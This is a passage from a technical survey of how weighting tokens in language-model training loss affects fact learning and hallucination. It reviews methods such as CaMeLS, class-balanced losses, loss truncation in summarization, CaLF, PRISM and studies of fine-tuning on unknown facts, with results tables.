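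The researchers compared CaMeLS with three simpler schemes: uniform weighting, training only on "salient spans" such as names and dates, and TF-IDF weights with the lowest-scoring 5% of words removed. They scored answers by F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. CaMeLS did best overall, salient spans and TF-IDF helped less, and uniform weighting barely helped. On the news articles, CaMeLS increased F1 by 0.308 for GPT-2 XL and 0.190 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. These are probably relative gains of 31% and 19%, because the researchers plot relative changes and the starting scores in their other tests were low.

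In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to answer questions with a document in the prompt, then gave it an unrelated document so that it had to answer from its parameters. Its F1 on the *New York Times* questions was 0.069, and updating the model with CaMeLS raised it to 0.116. That was still far below the 0.729 the model scored without any update when the prompt contained the right document.

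Uniform weighting may also have failed for a reason unrelated to facts. The uniformly weighted model's answers got steadily worse as it trained on the news stream, but they improved when the researchers gave it more practice at answering questions afterward. So part of the damage was to its general ability to answer questions. CaMeLS directly rewards keeping that ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other tokens outweighing the factual ones. However, the extra practice did not produce a significant gain for many of the models.

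*Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026), by another group, retrained CaMeLS and two alternatives, uniform weighting and salient spans, as baselines for a different method. The best learning rates for the two alternatives were usually about 15 times smaller than the best rate for CaMeLS. That would make sense if larger uniform updates did more harm than good.

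Token weights learned with an 82-million-parameter stand-in also improved GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Weights learned on one stream typically beat the simpler schemes on another. Applying them to GPT-2 XL added about 1% to the time per document. However, training the weighting model took thousands of documents with matching questions and answers, which a developer may not have.

### Equal weight for each role

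Heimann and Jacob need no second model, but someone must first label each token with its role. If there are K roles and n_c tokens have role c, their class-balanced loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\ell_i$$

where ℓ_i is the next-token loss on token i. The span-balanced version averages over unbroken runs of same-role tokens in the same way.

The housing law set contains yes-or-no facts from 25 states and other jurisdictions, and the researchers kept 23 more jurisdictions out of training. Their main score is the chance that, on the same question, the model gives "Yes" a higher probability for a place where "Yes" is correct than for one where it isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. They also measured citation recall, the share of cases in which the model ranks the right citation above nine real citations from other places.

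They also tested several rival methods. SFT-GO sorts tokens into groups and puts extra weight on the group with the highest loss. PriFT, from Wang and colleagues, takes its weights from the original model's probabilities.

| Training | Answer score, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Answer score, Llama 3.1-8B | Citation recall, Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.507 | 0.580 |
| Uniform weights | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.988 |
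| Class-balanced | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.983 |
| Span-balanced | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.972 |
| Answers only | 0.768 | 0.727 | 0.379 |
| SFT-GO, its own groups | 0.630 | 0.529 | 0.980 |
| SFT-GO, the researchers' roles | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.968 |
| PriFT, by probability | 0.644 | 0.670 | 0.845 |
| Rho-1's rule | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.948 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.529 | 0.515 | 0.483 |

Balancing the weights more than doubled Qwen's gain from training, from 0.092 with uniform weights to 0.209. The gain was smaller on jurisdictions left out of training, where the span-balanced model scored 0.603, compared with 0.576 for uniform weights and 0.541 for the untrained model, so most of the gain came from learning particular facts.

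On Qwen, training on the answers alone taught the answers about as well, but it lowered the model's recall of citations below the untrained model's level. Citations are factual tokens too, and the weight that uniform training gives them does teach the model something.

The researchers varied the citations' share of the weight between about a third and 81%, its value under uniform weighting. The answer score rose as that share fell, with a correlation of −0.945 over nine settings.

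### Which part of the method matters?

On the housing answers, Dynamic Fine-Tuning did worse than no training for Qwen and barely better for Llama, as expected, because it gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. Rho-1's rule and PriFT both did worse than uniform weights on Qwen and better on Llama. SFT-GO did badly with its own groups, which it forms from TF-IDF scores, but matched the balanced losses on this test when it used the researchers' roles. It also kept more citations from the jurisdictions left out of training (recall of 0.720, against 0.624 for the span-balanced loss). Knowing which tokens state the answer seems to matter more here than the exact rule for weighting them.

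Heimann and Jacob tested this by dividing the text in other ways. When they shuffled the lengths of the true runs within each example, so that the groups no longer lined up with the answers, training recovered 9% of the gain over uniform weights. A looser random grouping did worse than uniform weights. Groups based on how surprising each token was did no better than random ones. Labelling the roles with a large language model recovered most of the gain, which they report as 85% in one place and 98.8% in another.

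Part of the class-balanced loss's advantage comes from larger training steps. At the start of training, its gradient was 2.6 times as large as that of the uniform loss. When the researchers lowered its learning rate so that its first steps matched the uniform loss's in size, its lead on the answer score fell from 0.108 to 0.027. But taking larger steps with uniform weights doesn't close the gap. The best learning rate they found for uniform weights, 2.5 times the shared one, raised the score only from 0.652 to 0.685. With each method at its own best rate, the balanced loss leads by 0.090.

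In another control, the researchers kept all the answers but trained on only some of the citations, which cut the citations' share of the training tokens to about 30%, close to their share of the weight under the class-balanced loss. If that share alone determined the answer score, the score should have matched the balanced loss's 0.760. It was 0.690 when every pass through the data used the same citations, and 0.571, lower than with uniform weights, when each pass used different ones. Heimann and Jacob conclude that the structure of the loss also matters, but they don't identify why the second version scored so low.

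The advantage also grew with model size. In the Qwen family, the class-balanced loss had no lead over uniform weights at 0.8 billion parameters, a lead of 0.025 at 4 billion, and a lead of 0.108 at 9 billion. Rewording the test questions lowered the scores for both kinds of training by 0.066 and left the lead unchanged, which suggests that the model hadn't merely memorized their wording.

Rival weighting rules can do well on other tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 medical exam questions and averaged its scores on three exams. It scored 31.4% before training, 33.4% after training with uniform weights and 35.8% with PriFT's probability weights. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the original model assigned the lowest probabilities gave 35.7%. Training only on the most probable half gave 30.6%, lower than before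 training. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), four published weighting rules beat uniform weights on a biomedical test with a 70-billion-parameter model. One of them, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, scored 0.509 on the housing answers for Qwen, worse than the untrained model.

### Altered statutes, missing values and drug doses

Heimann and Jacob also taught the models false values, which can't already be in their training data. For the invented state, they altered 229 statutes and presented each one under four different headings. They checked before and after training whether the model gave the altered value a higher probability than the true one. Qwen did so for 13.3% of the values before training, 90.9% after training with uniform weights and 95.4% after training with either balanced loss.

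Uniform weighting worked well here even though the altered values received only 2.2% of the weight. Each value appeared 12 times, once per heading in each of three passes. A model can evidently learn a fact that has a small share of the weight if the fact appears several times in quick succession. An obscure fact would appear far less often in pre-training.

By contrast, training with Dynamic Fine-Tuning made the altered values less probable. Qwen's loss on them rose from 4.99 to 12.56 nats per token. Training on the surrounding text can lower the probability of tokens that get almost no weight in the loss.

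Before training on the drug labels, the models already strongly favored the true doses over the altered ones. After training with the class-balanced loss, Qwen favored the altered dose in 79.9% of cases, compared with 60.5% for SFT-GO using the researchers' roles and 54.4% for uniform weights with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The gain was larger for the drug labels than for the statutes, although the balanced loss multiplied the doses' weight by only 3.4, compared with about 23 for the altered statutes. Uniform weights already worked for over 90% of the statutes, which left little room for improvement. A fact's share of the weight is therefore a poor guide to how much reweighting will help.

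The experiment with real statutes comes closest to correcting hallucinations, because the values it taught were true. The researchers selected values that the model, before this training, had ranked below a false alternative in two checks. The class-balanced loss raised the score on the trained facts from zero to about 97%, and the two balanced losses corrected more facts than the other methods did.

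The researchers also tested 750 facts that the original Qwen model had got right. Training with the class-balanced loss made the model get more of these wrong than uniform training did, but it also fixed more errors. For each extra percentage point of known facts lost, it fixed an extra 1.73 percentage points of the errors.

The two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. Qwen got about 770 right and 368 wrong of the 1,138 statutory values that Heimann and Jacob first checked. If the ratio held for all of them, breaking an extra 1% of the first group would lose about eight facts and fixing an extra 1.73% of the second would gain about six, so the model would be slightly less accurate overall than after uniform training. The balance would be better for a model that got fewer of the values right at the start.

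The same kind of weighting made little difference to accuracy when the answer could be worked out. On school mathematics problems, Heimann and Jacob gave the final answer as much weight as all the working before it. The fine-tuned model solved 67.4% of the test problems, compared with 68.4% under uniform weights, a difference within the noise. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the extra weight on the answer reduced this effect. The refusal rate fell from 95.5% before fine-tuning to 81.0% with uniform weights and 85.7% with the extra weight.

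### Ranking a fact and writing it

Most of these scores come from comparing probabilities for a few supplied answers, with the rest of the text already correct. Hallucination occurs when a model writes its own text, so Heimann and Jacob also had Qwen continue the invented state's statutes from the point where a value belonged. Qwen always chose the most probable token, and they looked for the value in the next sixty characters.

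| Result | Before training | Uniform weights | Span-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered value more probable than the true one | 13.3% | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| Writes the altered value | 0.0% | 4.7% | 19.6% |
| Writes the true value | 11.4% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Writes neither | 88.6% | 85.9% | 76.6% |

The balanced loss made the model about four times as likely to write the value it had learned, but it still wrote something else in three quarters of cases. This may be because a typical learned value had a probability of only about 23%. After span-balanced training, the loss on the altered values averaged 0.43 nats per token, and these values average 3.4 tokens, which gives a total loss of about 1.5 nats. A value with that probability easily outranks a single rival value, but the model can also write many other continuations.

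The advantage in housing law was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. In a single run with 150 questions, the model answered 81.3% correctly after training with the balanced loss and 78.0% after training with uniform weights, a difference of five questions.

Another limit is that every legal and medical example follows a template, so the researchers knew where the fact was. When a language model had to find the altered values in the statutes, it got 29.3% of them wrong, often choosing another plausible number, and the advantage over uniform weights disappeared. Random labelling errors at about the same rate did almost no harm, so systematic errors are worse than random ones. Heimann and Jacob work for a company, Ivo AI, and tested their own method in a preprint. They reimplemented the main rival methods in the same software, which keeps the conditions equal but leaves room for errors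 that the original developers might have caught.

### When the passage gives the answer away

The loss on a fact can be small even when the model hasn't stored the fact, because the text before it may make it easy to predict. Suppose a passage says that Ada Lovelace died in 1852 at the age of 36 and then gives her birth year. A model can narrow the year down to 1815 or 1816 from the passage alone. Its loss on "1815" will be low, so training on the passage does little to make it store the date. Someone who later asks when Lovelace was born won't supply those clues.

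Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found signs of this in knowledge editing, which updates a trained model's parameters to change selected facts. Their editing methods train on a passage of ordinary prose with the usual loss, averaged over all its tokens. Before any editing, they measured the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such passages. It fell towards the end, although the later sentences also contained facts new to the model. The loss still fell when they shuffled the sentences, so the later facts weren't simply easier.

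Edited models could recite a passage without being able to use its contents. In one test, models edited with a standard method that retrains a single component reproduced the passages almost perfectly, but only 16.1% of their answers to questions about single facts contained the complete key phrase. Recall was worse for facts later in the passage, where the initial loss had been lower.

The researchers' remedy, called Foveated, makes the preceding text less useful as a clue during training. A language model uses each token's position in the text, and Foveated randomly shifts the positions of the prompt and earlier sentences while leaving the sentence being learned intact. The shifts change at every training step, so the model can't rely on a fixed link between the earlier text and the fact. After training, the positions return to normal. In editors that directly adjust the parameters, each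 token keeps the same weight as before, and when all shifts are zero, the loss is exactly the ordinary average over the passage.

The method increased the overlap between models' answers and the correct answers to single-fact questions in all 30 combinations of editor, model and dataset, by 4.4 points on average. For one widely used editor on a Llama model, the share of answers with the complete key phrase rose from 43.8% to 56.8%, and the model could still recite the passage. In one test, the overlap score was 20.8 with the original editor, 21.0 with the method's sentence-by-sentence loss but no shifts, and 25.1 with both, so almost all of the gain came from the shifts, which weaken the clues. In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a model updated with the original editor gave 1850 as Charles Alfred Pillsbury's birth year. With Foveated, it gave the correct year, 1842.

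If the loss on every sentence depends on clues that will be missing when the model is used, training partly rewards the model for using those clues, and multiplying the loss on a fact by five multiplies that reward too. Extra weight might still help, because the model has to store something to remove the remaining loss, but it wouldn't correct the mismatch between training and use.

### Ordinary prose

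Two other projects taught models facts from ordinary documents by changing the input text. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input during training. It tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia facts about little-known subjects, profiles of 24 fictitious companies and two technical books. A second model judged the answers to questions about the documents.

| Training | Average over the four sets | Fictitious companies |
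|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary next-token loss | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| Next-token loss with corrupted input | 23.0% | 21.2% |

Ordinary training on the documents raised the average by 3.8 points, while corrupting the input raised it by 9.2. These results agree with the finding that models rely on the surrounding text instead of storing the fact. Most answers were still wrong with either method.

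*SPA* (2026) instead trains on many synthetic texts about each passage. On 200 Wikipedia passages, a model trained on five texts per passage answered 58.2% of questions correctly, and training on 27 per passage gave a better result. The full version of this training set has about 120 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the original passages. As with the invented biographies, the model gets more training on each fact, in varied wording.

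Heimann and Jacob interpret their own results similarly. Forcing the housing law model to write a well-formed citation did not improve its score (0.560, against 0.580 with ordinary generation), which suggests that the model lacked the knowledge rather than just failing to express it. They regard more varied wording as the most promising next step. Since this changes the training text and not the loss, a developer could combine it with other token weights.

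## Should tokens with high loss get more weight or less?

The experiments with statutes and drug labels worked because the researchers knew which tokens stated the fact. In most text nobody has marked those tokens, and loss is an imperfect way to find them. Giving high-loss tokens more weight should help if factual tokens are hard to predict and get too little weight. But a token can also have a high loss because nothing the model has read supports it, and training on such a token teaches the model to make up details. Researchers who build summarization models have therefore often removed high-loss text from the training loss.

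### Headlines with facts that the article lacks

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) trained models to write news headlines. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large news collection, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text given to the model. In one example, the headline adds "Thursday" to the text's report that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability there must also write dates in many other headlines, where they will often be wrong.

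The loss summed over a headline averaged 34.3 for headlines with added facts and 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 had added facts, so a very high loss was a fairly good sign of unsupported content in this dataset.

Kang and Hashimoto trace the problem to the logarithm. The loss on a headline has no upper limit, so a model can't afford to give any training headline a probability near zero, even an invalid one. They would rather have a model whose headlines are hard to tell from human ones. The total variation distance D measures this. It is 0 if even the best possible judge can only guess which headlines are the model's, and 1 if the judge is always right, so a few bad headlines can change it only a little. They prove that if training leaves out a fraction c of the data, then

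$$D^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}R + 2c + c^2$$

where R is the reducible loss on the data that remains. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite, but D is only 0.1, and the formula guarantees that D is at most 0.46. In the headline experiments, however, Kang and Hashimoto left out 60% of the data. The right-hand side is then at least 1.56, and since D can never exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing at that setting.

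Their method, loss truncation, starts with ordinary training on all the headlines. This makes the losses informative and lets the model learn fluent phrasing even from headlines with added facts. After that, the method ignores every headline whose loss is above a cutoff, which it keeps re-estimating from the last 10,000 examples. It dropped 60% of headlines, but only about 35% had added facts, so at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines had none.

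Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline was also in the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, human headlines 3.63, and headlines from an ordinary model with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence, 3.51. But for the truncated model, the software generated many headlines and picked one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. The workers didn't rate the truncated model without this selection step or the ordinary model with it, so the step could account for part of the gain. It also made the headlines much less varied.

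### Dropping tokens instead of whole summaries

A summary usually contains a few unsupported words among many supported ones. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore applied the cutoff to single tokens. It used XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Earlier work had found unsupported content in about 70% of its training summaries. Models trained on XSum learned to copy from the article early in training and to add unsupported details later, so longer training produced more factual errors.

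Goyal and colleagues trained a model normally for 5,000 steps and then, for another 5,000, ignored the half of the tokens with the highest loss. According to an automatic checker, this lowered the error rate without making the summaries copy more from the article. Dropping whole summaries with a high average loss did not have the same effect. They suggest that three or four wrong words in a summary of 20 hardly change its average loss, just as a wrong city hardly changes the average over a sentence.

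In one example, the summary says that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a new two-year contract "until 2018". The article gives neither his first name nor the year, and "Jack" and "2018" both had a high loss, so training dropped them. It also dropped "flank", the first piece of the unsupported word "flanker", but kept the second piece, which is easy to guess after the first. For a while it also dropped "Bristol", although the article names the club.

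Goyal and colleagues also tried the reverse on two other news sets, ignoring the 20% of tokens with the lowest loss to stop the model from copying whole phrases. Its summaries became less like the articles, but across the three sets, models that copied less generally made more factual errors. So the same method can favor accuracy or originality, depending on whether the developer ignores high-loss or low-loss tokens.

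### When unsupported names are easy to predict

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the premise that unsupported text has a higher loss. They used five datasets: XSum, the CNN/DailyMail news summaries, plain-language versions of Cochrane medical reviews, and two sets of simplified sentences, MedEasi (medical) and ASSET (general). They counted a name, number, date or medical condition as unsupported if it did not appear in the source text.

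Whole summaries with and without unsupported entities had almost the same loss, so no loss cutoff could separate them cleanly. The loss on the entities differed more. The table gives the average loss per token for supported and unsupported entities in summaries with at least one unsupported entity. The model was BART-Large-XSum, an open summarization model, measured before and after one pass of further training on each set.

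| Dataset | Unsupported, before | Supported, before | Unsupported, after | Supported, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 2.45 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| MedEasi | 2.23 | 0.77 | 2.07 | 0.44 |
| ASSET | 2.55 | 0.66 | 3.39 | 0.30 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 2.91 | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| XSum | 1.87 | 1.93 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

On Cochrane, unsupported entities had about four times the loss of supported ones before the further training. Supported entities in entirely clean summaries had a similarly low loss, 0.52. On XSum, unsupported entities had the lower loss, so dropping high-loss tokens would tend to remove the supported entities and keep the unsupported ones.

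A likely reason is that the starting model had already trained on XSum. If it had learned there to add plausible names and dates, those additions would no longer have high loss. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that such details appear late in training, and it means that a cutoff could work at one stage of training and fail at a later one. However, the figures from before the further training may be unreliable. The average loss on tokens outside the entities was 19.0 on XSum, while guessing uniformly among BART's roughly 50,000 vocabulary items would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so something other than the text may have affected the measurement.

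Flores and Cohan then ranked summaries by the total loss on their entities alone and dropped those with the highest loss. They also tried deleting every sentence with an unsupported entity from the training summaries, without using the loss. The next table gives the share of generated texts that contained at least one unsupported entity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Truncation by whole summary | Truncation by entity loss | Unsupported sentences deleted |
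|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Truncation by entity loss did best on Cochrane and ASSET, where the gap in loss was wide, and had little effect on the two news sets, where the gap was narrow or reversed. But on Cochrane, the overlap between the generated text and the reference summaries fell by about half, from 44.7 to 21.8 on a standard score. Leaving out details that the model shouldn't have written can explain only part of that drop.

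On the news sets, comparing the summary with its source worked better than using the loss. The CNN/DailyMail result is the clearest because deleting sentences removed less than 1% of its examples. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so deleting it removed nearly half of the examples. Even then, 70% of the outputs had an unsupported entity.

### More weight for words that the source supports

Checking text against its source can also identify tokens that deserve more weight. In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite those passages. Their method, CaLF, uses a small second model, called a factual consistency model, to estimate whether a passage supports a sentence.

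CaLF uses this second model twice in each round of training.

1. The main model writes many answers with citations. The software keeps those that the consistency model rates as well supported, relevantly cited and correct, and adds them to the training set, which starts with only four examples.
2. The software works out how much each token contributed to the consistency model's rating. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a result among contributors by measuring how the result changes when each one joins. The token that contributed most in each sentence gets a weight of 1 and the token that contributed least gets 0. Citation markers always get 1.

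In a sentence about who played a part in a film, the actor's name gets a much higher weight than "of" or "was". The extra weight goes only to text that has already passed a check for support.

The researchers tested the two steps with MistralOrca-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Citation recall measures how well the cited passages support the answer, and citation precision measures how relevant the citations are.

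| Training | Correct and supported by the passages | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples, uniform weights | 25.8 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Generated answers added, uniform weights | 29.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| Generated answers added, token weights | 33.8 | 84.1 | 83.8 |

By these figures, weighting alone added 8.3 points of recall and 11.9 of precision, although the paper's text gives gains of 6.3 and 8.2. Since citation markers always get the highest weight, the model may also learn to cite more often, for the same reason that heavier weights on place names made the ideal model name more places. That would be harmless here, because the benchmark expects a citation in every sentence.

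Aly and colleagues measured factual accuracy as the share of correct claims in generated biographies. It was 83.4% with the full method and 78.7% after ordinary training on the four examples, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the token weights from that of the extra answers. The model was also given retrieved passages. CaLF therefore mainly improves how a model uses sources, and the results are limited evidence of what it can recall without them.

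### A penalty for confidence in unsupported claims

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) fine-tunes models on chat answers written by another model, DeepSeek-V3. These answers can contain doubtful claims, which PRISM keeps while discouraging the fine-tuned model from becoming too confident about them.

Software first extracts the individual facts in each answer and marks the tokens that state them. Each sentence gets a risk score r between 0, for well supported, and 1. A sentence that relies on a riskier earlier one inherits the higher score. Training then uses the ordinary loss plus an extra term on the marked tokens:

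$$-\lambda\, r \log(1-p)$$

Here p is the model's probability for the token in the training text, and λ, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so it works against the ordinary loss only when the model is confident.

The penalty applies only if the token would still be the model's first choice after its probability shrank to (1 − r)p, where r is the risk, and the other probabilities were scaled up to keep the total at 1. For example, suppose p is 0.8, the next most likely token has probability 0.1, and r is 0.5. The two probabilities would become 0.4 and 0.3, so the penalty applies. If r were 0.8, they would become 0.16 and 0.42, so it wouldn't apply.

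Oddly, the penalty never applies to a sentence with the maximum risk, however confident the model is, because the sentence's tokens would have a reduced probability of zero. Under the published formula, the model still trains on that sentence with the ordinary loss.

The size of the effect follows from the gradients. The ordinary loss is an average over all tokens, and the penalty is an average over the marked ones. If a tenth of the tokens are marked and λ is 0.1, the two pushes on the token's score balance when

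$$1-p = r\,p \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With a risk of 0.5, the model would settle at a probability of about 0.67 for a token it would otherwise learn to predict with near certainty.

Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from three tests of factual accuracy. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method raised the average from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1-8B. These gains are small, and the one for Qwen3-4B may be noise. With three other values of λ, that model's average ranged from 73.7 to 74.1, and two of the three were below the 74.0 from ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the tests are trivia sets that give the model five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether its text agrees with a reference document. As with CaLF, the results mostly concern how well the model uses a source.

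### True facts that the model doesn't know

Unsupported claims are clearly worth removing from training, but true facts that the model has not learned are a harder case, because the purpose of giving factual tokens more weight is to teach those facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

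The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the training sets. A fact is well-known if the model's most probable answer was correct with every prompt before fine-tuning.

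| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known test facts wrong. Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

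$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

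All the unknown facts in this experiment were true. Giving more weight to high-loss tokens would emphasize these facts, because the model gives their answers little probability, and would presumably cause the harm sooner. Heimann and Jacob's balanced loss did similar damage to what the model already knew.

Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" stopped long training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered. With a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 passes. The model trained on replaced answers answered 58.7% of the questions at the early stop and 55.6% after 50 passes, and got 61.8% of those right both times. After 50 passes, it therefore answered about 34% of all questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with about 39% and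 61% for the ordinary model.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers and used question-answering accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Later work is consistent with their results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings by other groups. When models face an unfamiliar question, they imitate the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning, which would explain why replacing those answers with "I don't know" works. And after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

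### Four tokens with the same loss

Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.05 in each of the following cases. The loss is 3.00 nats every time, and the absolute values of the gradient on the model's logits sum to 1.90.

| Token in the training text | Status | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "London" as Lovelace's birthplace, which many other documents repeat | True and learnable | More weight |
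| An obscure poet's birthplace, which only one document gives | True but unpredictable | Depends on the stage of training |
| "Thursday" in a headline for an article that gives no day | Unsupported | No weight |
| "Paris" as Lovelace's birthplace, on a careless web page | False | No weight |

Any rule that sets a token's weight from its loss alone must treat these four tokens alike. If it gives them more weight, the model learns "London" and "Paris" faster. If it drops them, the model avoids training on "Thursday" but also doesn't learn from "London".

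More weight can help when a fact is true and learnable, as it did with the housing answers and with the answers that CaLF had already checked against their sources. The gains were largest when other text was available to confirm the fact, either in the training data or in the passages supplied with the question.

The poet's birthplace is a harder case. As with the invented biographies, the model may memorize one wording of the fact and be unable to use it elsewhere. In pre-training, there is little reason to give such a token extra weight. In fine-tuning, the results of Gekhman and colleagues support leaving the fact out, stopping early or changing the answer to "I don't know", unless the developer can supply enough varied text to teach the fact properly.

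Whether a token is unsupported depends on the task. In a summary of the rugby article, "Jack" is unsupported because the article doesn't give the player's first name. But a model that must answer sports questions from memory needs to learn that name. A cutoff that reduces hallucination in summaries could therefore remove useful knowledge from general training.

The clearest danger of giving tokens extra weight is that some of them are false. Extra weight also helped Heimann and Jacob's models learn deliberately false statutes. Removing high-loss tokens does not reliably prevent this, because a popular misconception has a low loss once the model has read it many times.

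Each method that does better than a plain cutoff brings in some other information.

| Method | What it does | Signal besides the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and Hashimoto | Ignores high-loss headlines | None |
| Goyal and colleagues | Ignore high-loss tokens | None |
| Flores and Cohan, truncation by entity | Ignores summaries with a high loss on names and numbers | A tagger for names and numbers |
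| Flores and Cohan, deletion | Deletes sentences from the training summaries | Whether each name or number is in the source |
| Aly and colleagues | Give more weight to tokens that tie an answer to its source | A factual consistency model |
| Xu and colleagues | Penalize confidence in risky claims | A risk score for each sentence |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Leave out or relabel unknown facts | The model's own answers to the question |

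The reference model in Rho-1 and the role labels of Heimann and Jacob serve the same purpose in other settings. Most of these signals need a source document, a labeled template or a question with a known answer, and ordinary web text comes with none of them. The signals can also take a lot of compute to produce. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort the facts in one set of short questions, and a pre-training set contains trillions of tokens.

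## Does the average also hide factual errors when it is used as a measurement?

Researchers also use the average next-token loss to score models, usually as perplexity, the exponential of that average. In the Lovelace sentence, the false "Paris" raises perplexity from 5.0 to 6.1 and the harmless comma raises it to 6.2, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which text is false. The Paloma benchmark gives a separate perplexity for each domain, but each is still an average over all the domain's tokens.

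### Key tokens in long documents

The problem is easiest to see in long documents. A model can have a low perplexity on them and still do poorly when it has to find something in them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*

One of their tests, LongEval, gives the model a long list of labeled lines and asks for the number stored under one label, such as 45129 for "tender-clause". Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. The researchers tested two models with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number was closely related to the models' accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

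Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a reference model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It computes each token's probability twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the most recent part, which was about 4,096 tokens in the main experiments. A key token must meet two conditions:

$$\log P_{\text{long}} - \log P_{\text{short}} > 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log P_{\text{long}} > -2$$

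The first means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability above 0.135 with the full text, which removes tokens that stay hard to predict. Here are four tokens from an imaginary report, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Recent text only | All preceding text | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's name, last mentioned 20 pages earlier | 0.01 | 0.60 | Yes |
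| The same name, repeated from the previous paragraph | 0.80 | 0.82 | No |
| The name of a new contractor | 0.0005 | 0.005 | No |
| "of" | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

On LongEval, the two conditions together distinguished answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. Fang and colleagues then computed the perplexity of various models on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation with benchmark scores close to −1.

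| Tokens in the average | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All, with more weight on those that gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
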